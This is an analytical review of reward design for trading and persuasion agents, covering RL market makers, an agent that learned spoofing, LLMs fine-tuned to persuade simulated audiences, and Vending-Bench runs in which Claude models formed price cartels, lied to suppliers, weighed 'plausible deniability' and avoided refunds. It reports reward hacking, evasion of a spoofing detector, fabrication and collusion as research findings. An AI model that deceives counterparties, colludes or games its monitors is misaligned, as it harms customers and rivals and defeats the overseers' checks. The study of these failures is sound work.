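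Some changes to a reward help an agent learn without altering which strategy is best. Suppose an agent buys a share at 99 when the mid-price is 100 and later sells it at 101. If its reward counts only cash, it receives −99 and then 101. If the reward also values the share at the mid-price, the agent receives 1 when it buys and another 1 when the mid-price rises to 101. The total is 2 either way, but the agent learns sooner that the purchase was good. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method, called potential-based reward shaping, and also subtracts γ times the size of the inventory at every step. That penalty does change which strategy is best, because no later reward offsets it. With γ at 0.01, holding ten shares reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, regardless of the price. The choice of γ therefore reflects a judgement about how much risk the owner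 should take.

### Dealers with risk penalties and market-share targets

Currencies and some other assets trade mainly in dealer markets, where each customer compares prices from several market makers, called dealers, and takes the best one. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) simulated such a market at J.P. Morgan in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*. At each step, 20 investors each buy or sell one unit. The learning dealer sets its buying and selling prices and can hedge by paying to trade away part of its inventory on an exchange. Its basic reward is what it earns from customers, minus the cost of hedging, plus any gain or minus any loss in the value of its inventory.

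With this reward alone, the dealer learned to compete on price. When a rival charged 50 per cent of the exchange's spread, the dealer learned to charge about 40 per cent. It also learned skewing without being programmed to do so. Skewing means making one of its two prices more attractive to bring its inventory back towards zero. For example, a dealer with too much stock lowers its selling price.

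When prices trended strongly upward, the dealer built up inventory as quickly as it could, and when they trended strongly downward, it held a negative inventory. Ganesh and colleagues count this as successful learning, since it is the most profitable response to a trend, while Spooner and colleagues redesigned their reward to discourage it. Both views are reasonable, because a simulation of profit-seeking dealers should include some that follow trends, but a firm that wants a steady market maker would prefer one that doesn't.

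Profit alone can also teach caution. In another experiment, hedging was free and the investors knew in advance how the price would move, so whatever the dealer bought from them soon lost value. The dealer learned to hedge much more than a rule-based rival did. It had no such reason to avoid risks whose gains and losses cancel out on average, so Ganesh and colleagues tested three penalties for them:

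- 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gains and losses on inventory over the last ten steps;
- 0.07 times the square of the latest gain or loss;
- 0.3 times the latest loss, with no penalty for a gain.

If the inventory gains 3 in one step and loses 3 in the next, the squared penalty subtracts 0.63 each time, while the penalty on losses subtracts nothing in the first step and 0.9 in the second. All three penalties reduced inventories and made the gains and losses on them less variable. Ganesh and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error, because a very large penalty made the dealer eliminate its risk by setting its prices so far apart that it stopped trading.

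In this first simulation, only the rule-based rival used market share, setting prices to win a target share of trade and then adjusting them for risk. It earned slightly more than the learner when it targeted half the market and ignored risk, but clearly less when it was strongly risk-averse. Ganesh and colleagues compared the dealers on total profit, which doesn't account for the risk a cautious rival avoided.

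Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, made market share part of the learning dealers' own reward, on the grounds that real dealers pursue it as well as profit. In the version they used, the reward at each step amounts to

ω × scale × (profit − γ × size of the gain or loss on inventory) + (1 − ω) × change in average market share.

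The weight ω sets how much profit matters relative to market share, γ sets the dealer's aversion to risk, and the scale makes profit and market share comparable. Suppose a dealer makes a profit of 10 in a step in which it lost 4 on inventory. With γ at 0.5, its risk-adjusted profit is 8. Lower prices would have reduced this to 3 but raised its average market share by 0.01. If the scale is 0.001, lowering prices takes 0.005ω from the reward and adds 0.01(1 − ω), so the dealer should cut its prices only if ω is below two thirds.

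Because the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, it discourages bets on price direction more strongly than its size might suggest. With γ at 0.5, such a bet has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to earn a positive reward on average. But the penalty disappears when the price doesn't move, so a dealer can hold inventory freely in a calm market.

Vadori and colleagues trained a single neural network to play dealers with many weights, by giving it each dealer's weights as an input. The dealers learned to balance hedging, which means paying the exchange to take the stock, and skewing, which means offering customers a better price to take it. Skewing may also win customers, so a dealer that values market share probably has an extra reason to prefer it.

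Market share is a risky reward on its own. With ω at 0, a dealer's reward doesn't depend on how much money it makes, as with the earlier seller that was rewarded for units sold and ended up giving its goods away. A dealer's share can also grow because its competitors have become more cautious, even if its own service hasn't improved. Vadori and colleagues mention this effect in connection with calibration, in which a separate learning agent adjusts the mix of dealers until the simulated market matches known facts about the real one, such as a particular dealer's market share.

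### An agent that learned to spoof

The inventory term in the profit formula rewards the agent whenever the price moves in its favour, whatever the cause. In Spooner and colleagues' simulator, the agent could not cause such a move because the historical orders were fixed. If other traders react to the agent's orders, the same term rewards it for influencing them.

Spoofing means placing orders that one does not intend to carry out, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. US law has banned it since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and defines it by the trader's "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether an agent rewarded for profit would learn to spoof by accident. Under the official guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd thinks an agent that learned to spoof this way might not break the current rules.

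The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded at random around their own estimates of the share's value, and another 500 bought when the price looked low and sold when it looked high. The remaining ten were fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book, which made them vulnerable to misleading orders.

The agent used Q-learning, the same table-based method as many of the pricing experiments. Its reward was its dollar gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. It could choose among actions that are each legitimate by themselves: buying immediately, placing an order to buy slightly below the current price, refreshing or cancelling its orders, selling, or doing nothing.

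After ten simulated days of training, the agent was spoofing. Its average daily profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000, depending on the size of the orders it could place. A version that could not place waiting orders or cancel them earned $405 a day.

Neither the reward nor any instruction mentioned spoofing, so this is good evidence that a plain profit reward can lead to it. However, Byrd had first used a hand-written strategy to check that spoofing was possible and profitable with the actions available to the agent. The agent therefore only had to find a profitable combination of a few suitable actions, which is much easier than inventing the tactic in an open-ended market.

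### Adding a recogniser to the reward

Byrd then tried to prevent the behaviour with a recogniser, a neural network that scores from 0 to 1 how closely a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations resemble spoofing. Byrd trained it on about 1.7 million such sequences, about 3 per cent of them from a hand-written spoofing program. On a separate test set of more than 500,000 sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

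One method, reward shaping, lowers the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score).

A sale that makes $1,000 earns a reward of 100 if the score is 0.9 and 950 if it is 0.05. Losses count in full. If the formula also applied to them, a high score would shrink them, and spoofing would partly protect the agent's reward from losing trades.

The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each choice, the program calculates the score each possible action would lead to and multiplies the action's estimated value by 1 minus that score. This makes the agent less likely to choose profitable actions that look like spoofing. However, shrinking a negative value moves it closer to zero, so the formula can also make a bad action more likely. This apparently did little harm in the experiment, where the reranking agent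 had the lowest scores of any agent able to spoof.

| Agent | Average recogniser score | Agent's daily profit | Average daily result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
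| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods left the agent with about a third of the profit earned by the unrestricted learner with the largest orders, of 2,500 shares. The most profitable spoofer, an unrestricted learner with orders of 1,500 shares, earned $120,997, and the guided agents earned less than a fifth of that. They also avoided the rare but very large losses that the unrestricted learner suffered. Byrd suspects these losses happened when other traders accepted orders that were only meant to mislead.

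### When the recogniser becomes a target

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof, but explicitly equates spoofing with a high score from the recogniser. Reward shaping trains the agent to keep that score low. A low score at the end of training could therefore mean that the agent has stopped misleading other traders, or that it has found a way to mislead them that the recogniser does not detect.

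The order-book traders' losses are a better check, because they are not part of the agent's reward. They fell by almost 90 per cent when Byrd added the recogniser, but were still about 50 times as large as when the agent traded honestly. The guided agents also earned about 40 to 50 times as much as the honest ones.

Some of this profit may be legitimate, since the guided agents could place waiting orders to buy below the market price and the honest agents never did. Some may come from occasional spoofing, as the average scores were low but not zero. The agents may also have learned a related tactic that the recogniser had never seen. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the agents' orders and how the other traders responded to them, not just the averages.

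The recogniser would probably be easier to fool than its test results suggest. All its examples of spoofing came from variations of one hand-written program, and the final version used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. These features identified spoofing almost perfectly in the training data, but Goodhart's law suggests this relationship would weaken once an agent is rewarded for a low score. A simple learner with six actions and ten days of training had little opportunity to find a disguise, but a more capable one would have much more. Byrd cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which one network learned to disguise spoofing as market making while another learned to detect it.

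Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the recogniser detects, and recommends using several recognisers together. A developer could also keep one out of training and use it only to judge the finished agent. Removing the ability to cancel orders is safer still, since it prevented spoofing completely in Byrd's market. But a market maker cannot do its job without cancelling and replacing orders as prices change.

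### Other simulated manipulators

In earlier work, the agent had less to discover. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave a simulated trader separate honest and manipulative actions, so it only had to learn when manipulation was profitable. Takanobu Mizuta's *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020) comes closer to independent discovery. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and modifies the best-scoring strategies, and the algorithm found a way to push up a price and then sell. The strategy worked because other traders in the artificial market followed trends.

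That summary of Mizuta's result comes from *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026). The paper replaces the other traders with a formula for how orders move the price. Under this formula, an order ten times as large moves the price by only about 26 per cent more. Many small purchases can therefore raise the price by more than a single large sale lowers it. The agent trades for 21 steps and must finish with no shares, so on average it can profit only by moving the price.

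Tsaknaki and colleagues compared this agent, trained on 500 simulated trading periods, with a trader who knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The agent made a small, statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility (random variation in the price). With 500 orders, the other trader lost money on average at every level. With 5,000, that trader did worse than the agent at medium volatility but better at low volatility.

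At the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated from actual Microsoft share prices, neither the agent nor the trader made a significant profit, and neither did the best strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market. The medium level was less than a fifth of the highest. The experiment therefore shows that a learning agent can find manipulation efficiently in an unusually calm market, but offers little evidence that it could do so under realistic conditions.

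The reward in this study also makes the result harder to interpret. As printed, it is

price × shares bought − κ × (shares bought)²,

where κ sets the cost of trading and a sale counts as a negative purchase. This formula pays the agent for spending money. If the price is 100 and κ is 0.0003, buying one share earns a reward of almost 100, although the agent's cash falls by about 100. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the agent learned to buy for 20 steps because of the form of this reward, and that it sold instead when they reversed the sign. The rules then forced it to undo its position in the last step, which completed the manipulative pattern.

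So the agent did not have to discover the whole pattern, but it still had to choose suitable amounts. According to the study's equations, buying the same amount for 20 steps and then selling everything is profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units, and the agent could buy up to 15. A reward equal to the actual change in cash, with no forced trade at the end, would be a cleaner test of whether the agent can discover manipulation.

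### Posts that move prices

In a more recent experiment, the agent could influence other traders through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, rewarded an agent for the percentage change in its portfolio's value. At each step, the agent chose how much to trade and a number between −1 and 1. A language model turned that number into a post about the share, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Another simulated trader read a sample of posts and bought or sold according to their mood.

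The reward did not depend on whether a post was true. The agent had no information about what the number meant and could only learn how its choices affected its portfolio. The language model wrote the false claims. In one post, it reported a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place.

Byrd ran the market 180 times without the agent's posts and 180 times with them, using eight US shares and an index fund. With posts, the agent's average daily profit rose from about $533 to $803, with increases for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader in its own favour.

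That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the spoofing experiment. Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had learned from. Each security had only 20 runs, and for most of them the standard deviation of daily profit was well over $1,000. The other trader also followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to ignore misleading posts. On average it lost only about $2 a day more when the agent posted, while the agent gained about $270. Most of the extra profit must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from the replayed historical orders, which could not react to the agent.

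## Language models trained to win simulated customers and voters

In Byrd's experiment with social media posts, the trading program learned from its results but the language model that wrote the posts did not. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models directly on whether an audience preferred what they wrote. This differs from Vending-Bench, where models deceive suppliers while pursuing a goal stated only in a prompt. The title *Moloch's Bargain* refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves all competitors worse off.

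### A choice between two messages

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings: sales, elections and social media. The models turned Amazon descriptions of electronics products into one-paragraph pitches, candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into posts. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source.

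Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the audience of 20 characters. Their short biographies come from a collection of film characters, and the published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character reads two messages, writes down its thoughts and picks the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. It has to pick one of the two, and it never sees the original description, biography or article.

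Suppose a model writes two pitches for a watch case. One leaves out the material, and the other calls it soft silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. (One of the trained models did invent this detail.) If 11 of the 20 customers choose the silicone pitch, the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps that pitch along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. It then adjusts the model to minimise

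−log P(winning text | product description),

which makes the winning text more probable. This amounts to a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The nine customers who preferred the accurate pitch have no effect on the result.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought:

−log P(winning text | description) − λ × sum over customers of log P(customer's thoughts | description, both pitches).

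El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. If a customer wrote that silicone sounded comfortable, the model is trained to predict that remark, so it can learn which part of the pitch worked. Neither method includes a check that the case is made of silicone.

### Win rates and flagged messages

After training, each model competed with its untrained version on the test items. The table gives the trained model's share of the choices in percentage points above 50, the share expected if the two were equally persuasive. To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about every message. "Unsupported claims" in the table means misrepresentation in sales, and in elections and social media it means figures that are not in the source. "Other harm" means populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts in social media. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for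 text feedback.

| Setting, model and method | Gain | Unsupported claims, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, RFT | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | |
| Sales, Qwen, TFB | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | |
| Sales, Llama, RFT | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | |
| Sales, Llama, TFB | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | |
| Elections, Qwen, RFT | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections, Qwen, TFB | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
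| Elections, Llama, RFT | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections, Llama, TFB | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, RFT | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen, TFB | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama, RFT | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama, TFB | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

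Every run gained at least slightly, and 18 of the 20 measures of harm rose. The two exceptions were both for Llama's social media posts, which won more likes while containing fewer invented figures. Qwen and Llama started with very different rates of invented figures, but both ended at about 5 per cent after text feedback, so training on the same simulated readers may have moved them towards a similar style.

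Qwen's sales pitches are a different kind of exception. Training barely improved their success with simulated customers, yet misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under rejection fine-tuning and 40 per cent under text feedback.

The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it is because it combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. In the run that gained 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, come from a single run.

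### A reward for beating the rival

The reward in these experiments is relative: a message only has to do better than the one it is compared with. Suppose 18 of 20 customers would buy a product after reading an honest pitch, and 19 would buy it after reading one with an invented detail. A reward based on the number of buyers would be nearly the same for both pitches. But if the customers must choose between the pitches and 11 prefer the embellished one, the honest pitch gets no reward and the model trains only on the embellished one.

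A relative reward also breaks Wolpert and colleagues' condition that an agent's reward and the total should move in the same direction. Every customer buys exactly one product, so total sales can't change, and a seller can gain only what its rival loses. If one seller adopts the Llama model trained with text feedback, it wins about 56 per cent of customers. If its rival does the same, both return to 50 per cent, but the share of misleading pitches rises from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Neither seller can then go back to the untrained model without losing customers.

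This explains why a firm might keep using a model it knows is less honest, but it doesn't show that competition caused the dishonesty. During training, the two competing messages were drafts by the same model, and El and Zou did not train a model on a reward without a rival. Nor did they train one on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows why that comparison matters. Models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but so did models fine-tuned on a similar amount of Reddit data, and to a similar extent.

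### Small counts and an automated judge

Qwen's 57 per cent rise in misrepresentation is small in absolute terms, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The judge checked the messages three times, flagging 7 to 11 of the untrained model's pitches and 10 to 15 after text feedback, so the ranges overlap. The increase in invented figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is more convincing because it is larger and the three counts hardly varied. But repeating the judging does not show how much the result would vary if El and Zou repeated the training.

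They also compared the judge's labels with human labels on 20 messages per question. The labels matched on 18 of the 20 for four of the questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This is some evidence that the judge labels clear cases correctly, but 20 messages are too few to reliably detect errors that affect one message in a hundred.

The questions are narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation question tests only whether a message contains numbers or quantitative claims that are missing from its source. It flags a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from outside the source, and it would miss a false statement without numbers. The populism question tests for phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which need not be false. El and Zou count them as misalignment because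 such language oversimplifies issues and divides people, but about a quarter of the speeches already contained it before training.

The instruction to stay faithful did not prevent the increases, but it did not fail completely. After training, at least 92 per cent of messages in every setting had no flag for unsupported claims. The reward didn't enforce the instruction, because both drafts came from the same prompt and readers who had never seen the source could not tell which draft had followed it.

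### Simulated buyers and real ones

The results changed considerably when El and Zou repeated the experiments with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in win rate were mostly larger, and misrepresentation and populism rose in all four combinations of model and method. The other harms were less consistent. On average, disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. Across both audiences, the evidence is strongest for populist language and misleading sales pitches, although the counts are small.

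El and Zou also tested pitches for 49 products on people. Their 38 valid respondents chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. They report that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but their calculation treats all 925 answers as independent. Nineteen people judged each pair of pitches, and if one pitch is better written, most of them will prefer it. In the extreme case where all 19 always agreed, there would be only 49 independent results, and 56 per cent could easily occur by chance. Respondents also spent no money and received no product. The test suggests that the pitches appeal to people too, but it does not show that false claims were the reason.

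Other evidence on that last point is mixed. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) found that posts with distorted rhetoric on the Chinese platform Weibo received about 20 per cent more reposts and 22 per cent more likes than other posts from the same accounts. The readers were real, but the distortion may not have caused the difference. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other for work, and giving them explicit permission to deceive led to more lies but not more wins.

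A simulated audience can also stop predicting the real one once a model is trained on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational model that its developers tuned for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one version, the win rate measured by an automated reward model jumped to 70.7 per cent while engagement from real users got worse. The developers then set a rule to keep that win rate below 65 per cent. The reward model was a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for any benefit the conversations have.

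Sales have the same limitation in El and Zou's simulation, which ends when the customer chooses a product. The simulated customers never receive the case, so they can't discover that it isn't silicone and return it. A real shop that optimised its first sales in this way might lose money on refunds and bad reviews, which would give it a financial reason to describe its products accurately.

### Persuasion without a competitor

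A separate experiment from 2026 involves no rival at all. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A simulated juror reads three arguments and reports after each one how likely it is to convict, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

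final belief − initial belief.

Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge can check whether a claim has any basis in it. This test is more reliable than looking for new numbers.

With a stubborn juror whose belief began at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. Rewarding persuasion can therefore be enough to cause this kind of harm when the listener doesn't check the facts, even without a relative reward.

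The tactics most strongly associated with a large shift included false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them. Not all the inventions were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, models from later in training were worse at recognising them as false.

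### Adding accuracy to the reward

The obvious remedy is to score accuracy together with persuasion, and the way the two are combined matters. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reproduces a formula that AI agents wrote for ranking news articles:

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

An article that is certainly false keeps 30 per cent of its score, so it still ranks above an accurate article if it is more than 3.3 times as engaging. This rule was used for ranking, but a training reward of the same form would have the same loophole.

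Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic in a conversation, such as false information or threats. They also gave the models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Definitions alone had helped before training, but their effect faded once the models trained on persuasion, even when a model's reasoning correctly identified the unacceptable tactics. With the penalty, misaligned tactics fell by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger. Persuasion improved by 27 and 26 per cent, far less than without the penalty. The best results came from first fine-tuning the models on arguments free of misaligned tactics, written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then applying the penalty. Misaligned tactics fell by 72 and 61 per cent, and persuasion improved by 31 and 49 per cent.

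The penalty worked better against coercion than against falsehood, possibly because it applies once per kind of tactic, so six invented claims incur the same 0.3 penalty as one. Suppose an honest argument moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.5, for a reward of 0.4. Several invented claims that move the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 would earn 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is still more than the honest argument earns. The same language model also played the juror, supplied the penalty and judged the final results, so some of the apparent improvement may come from a shift to tactics that it doesn't detect, as with Byrd's spoofing recogniser.

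Training models to recognise falsehoods was less useful. They became almost perfect at identifying invented claims but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

Companies already train persuasive models on combined rewards. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a price negotiator at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business. Its reward combines human preferences and a language model's judgement with fixed rules, including checks against promising too much. In a trial on 9,653 real conversations, its success rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than an older dialogue system's. The figures are the company's own, and the two systems differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the checks, but the result suggests that such checks need not ruin sales. The penalties in *Learning to Sell* (2026), for formatting errors and selling at a loss, protect the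 seller rather than the buyer. Agent Bazaar extends the idea of a combined reward by training agents on several market outcomes together.

A designer can also change the simulated audience. In the telephone sales simulation of *IB-RL* (2026), one of the customer's internal scores drops by 0.15 when the seller falsely claims to offer the lowest price or exaggerates a guarantee. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested models as biased advisers to a listener who had learned to correct for their bias. Switching from openly biased reports to strategically vague ones made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons.

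Customers who check claims make lying less profitable too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulated customer service in which the company would save money by denying customers what it owed them. Among the models that lied often, about 18 per cent of lies succeeded against suspicious customers and 58 per cent against trusting ones. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying, while fine-tuning in the company's favour did not significantly increase it. These small training experiments are some evidence that a commercial objective does not always make a model less honest.

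## Language models told to maximise a bank balance: Vending-Bench

El and Zou rewarded their models during training each time an audience preferred their writing. In Vending-Bench 2, an already trained language model reads its goal in a prompt and then runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, made the test. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, also put AI agents in charge of real businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes two of these, a shop with two human employees and an earlier vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The founders think AI agents will run shops regardless, and want to be the first to try it while they can monitor every interaction.

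### Five hundred dollars and one year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders from them by email, and moves the delivered goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on factors including price, weather, season and day of the week. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

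Some simulated suppliers try to exploit the model with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

In the prompt, Andon Labs first mentions managing the machine effectively, but then tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The company chose this wording to specify exactly what models should optimise. The final balance is a narrow proxy for a well-run business. A model with $9,000 in the bank, $400 of stock and no complaints scores lower than one with $9,100, an empty machine and fifty unanswered refund requests.

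In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. A model can lie to suppliers or refuse refunds in either version, but it can fix prices with rivals only in Arena.

The final balance is a goal in the prompt, not a training reward, but it is unclear whether any company has trained the tested models on similar tasks. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained a new model to be a shopkeeper for the second phase of its own vending machine project, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. That statement does not cover later Claude models or other companies' models. Such training is possible, since *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) turns archived runs of a simulated wholesale business into training material for the model Qwen3.8-27B.

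### Cartels by email

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, averaged just over $8,000 in five solo runs, as Futurism reported, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. In Arena, Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, and organised a price cartel. Unlike the tacit collusion of the Q-learning programs, the agreement was explicit and in writing.

Accounts of the cartel's size differ. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal with one rival to sell bottled water for $3, while Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already working with GPT-5.2, so it was at least trying to bring in a third member. Opus 4.6 was competing in the ordinary way, not agreeing to fix prices, when it raised its Kit Kat prices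 by 75 per cent after a rival ran out, though TechRadar counts this against it too.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and found none of the other deception seen in earlier models. In one game, Opus 4.8 reasoned about whether collusion could get it reported, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. At other times it declined to collude, apparently to avoid a penalty. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing.

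Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors when it ran alone, and it lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Arena. Most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists had nothing to do with honesty, although the post's subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", might suggest that good behaviour lowered its earnings. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supposed membership. It often left its machine mostly empty. In Arena it charged far more than its rivals for Coke and kept the price up even when sales stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, possibly because it then had to condense its record of earlier events less often.

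Opus 4.7, one of the models that lied in negotiations, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. This difference could mean that honesty costs money, but nobody has measured how much of the discount came from the lies.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse than Opus 4.7 and still earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices; Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. It still finished behind both other models.

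In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs saw more such rationalising in Fable 5 than in any other model it had tested. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do. Andon Labs also suggests that models learn misconduct when their training rewards it. That could be true, but nobody can tell from a finished model's behaviour what its training rewarded.

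### Opus 5, its truces and its refunds

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on Andon Labs' account, reports that the model at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, proposing price floors and a division of products between sellers. It also broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one.

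Cartels and broken truces harm different people. If a truce was an agreement to end a price war, a seller that broke it deceived its rivals but gave customers lower prices. A designer who cares about customers should therefore worry more about the cartels that held than about the truces that Opus 5 broke. A single count of misconduct that included both would hide this difference.

Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 is its average from the solo runs, where there were no other agents. TechRepublic, however, presents it as the result of competition, achieved while Opus 5 broke agreements with other agents. In Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5, although Opus 5 had the higher solo average.

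The refunds are the clearest case of bad behaviour earning almost nothing. Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both totals cover six games, the difference is about $108 a game. Average final balances were between about $7,900 and $10,500 in the Arena games that Andon Labs ran with other models in September 2026, so $108 would be little more than 1 per cent of a final balance. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success because it had saved hundreds of dollars. A saving of $400 would be only 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's average solo balance.

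The models still had a reason to refuse refunds, because each payment slightly lowers the balance. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that there was no clear penalty for ignoring the emails. Andon Labs doesn't list a seller's treatment of earlier customers among the factors that affect sales. A real shop owner would expect some customers who were refused refunds to stay away or warn others.

### Opus 5.5 and the invented quotes

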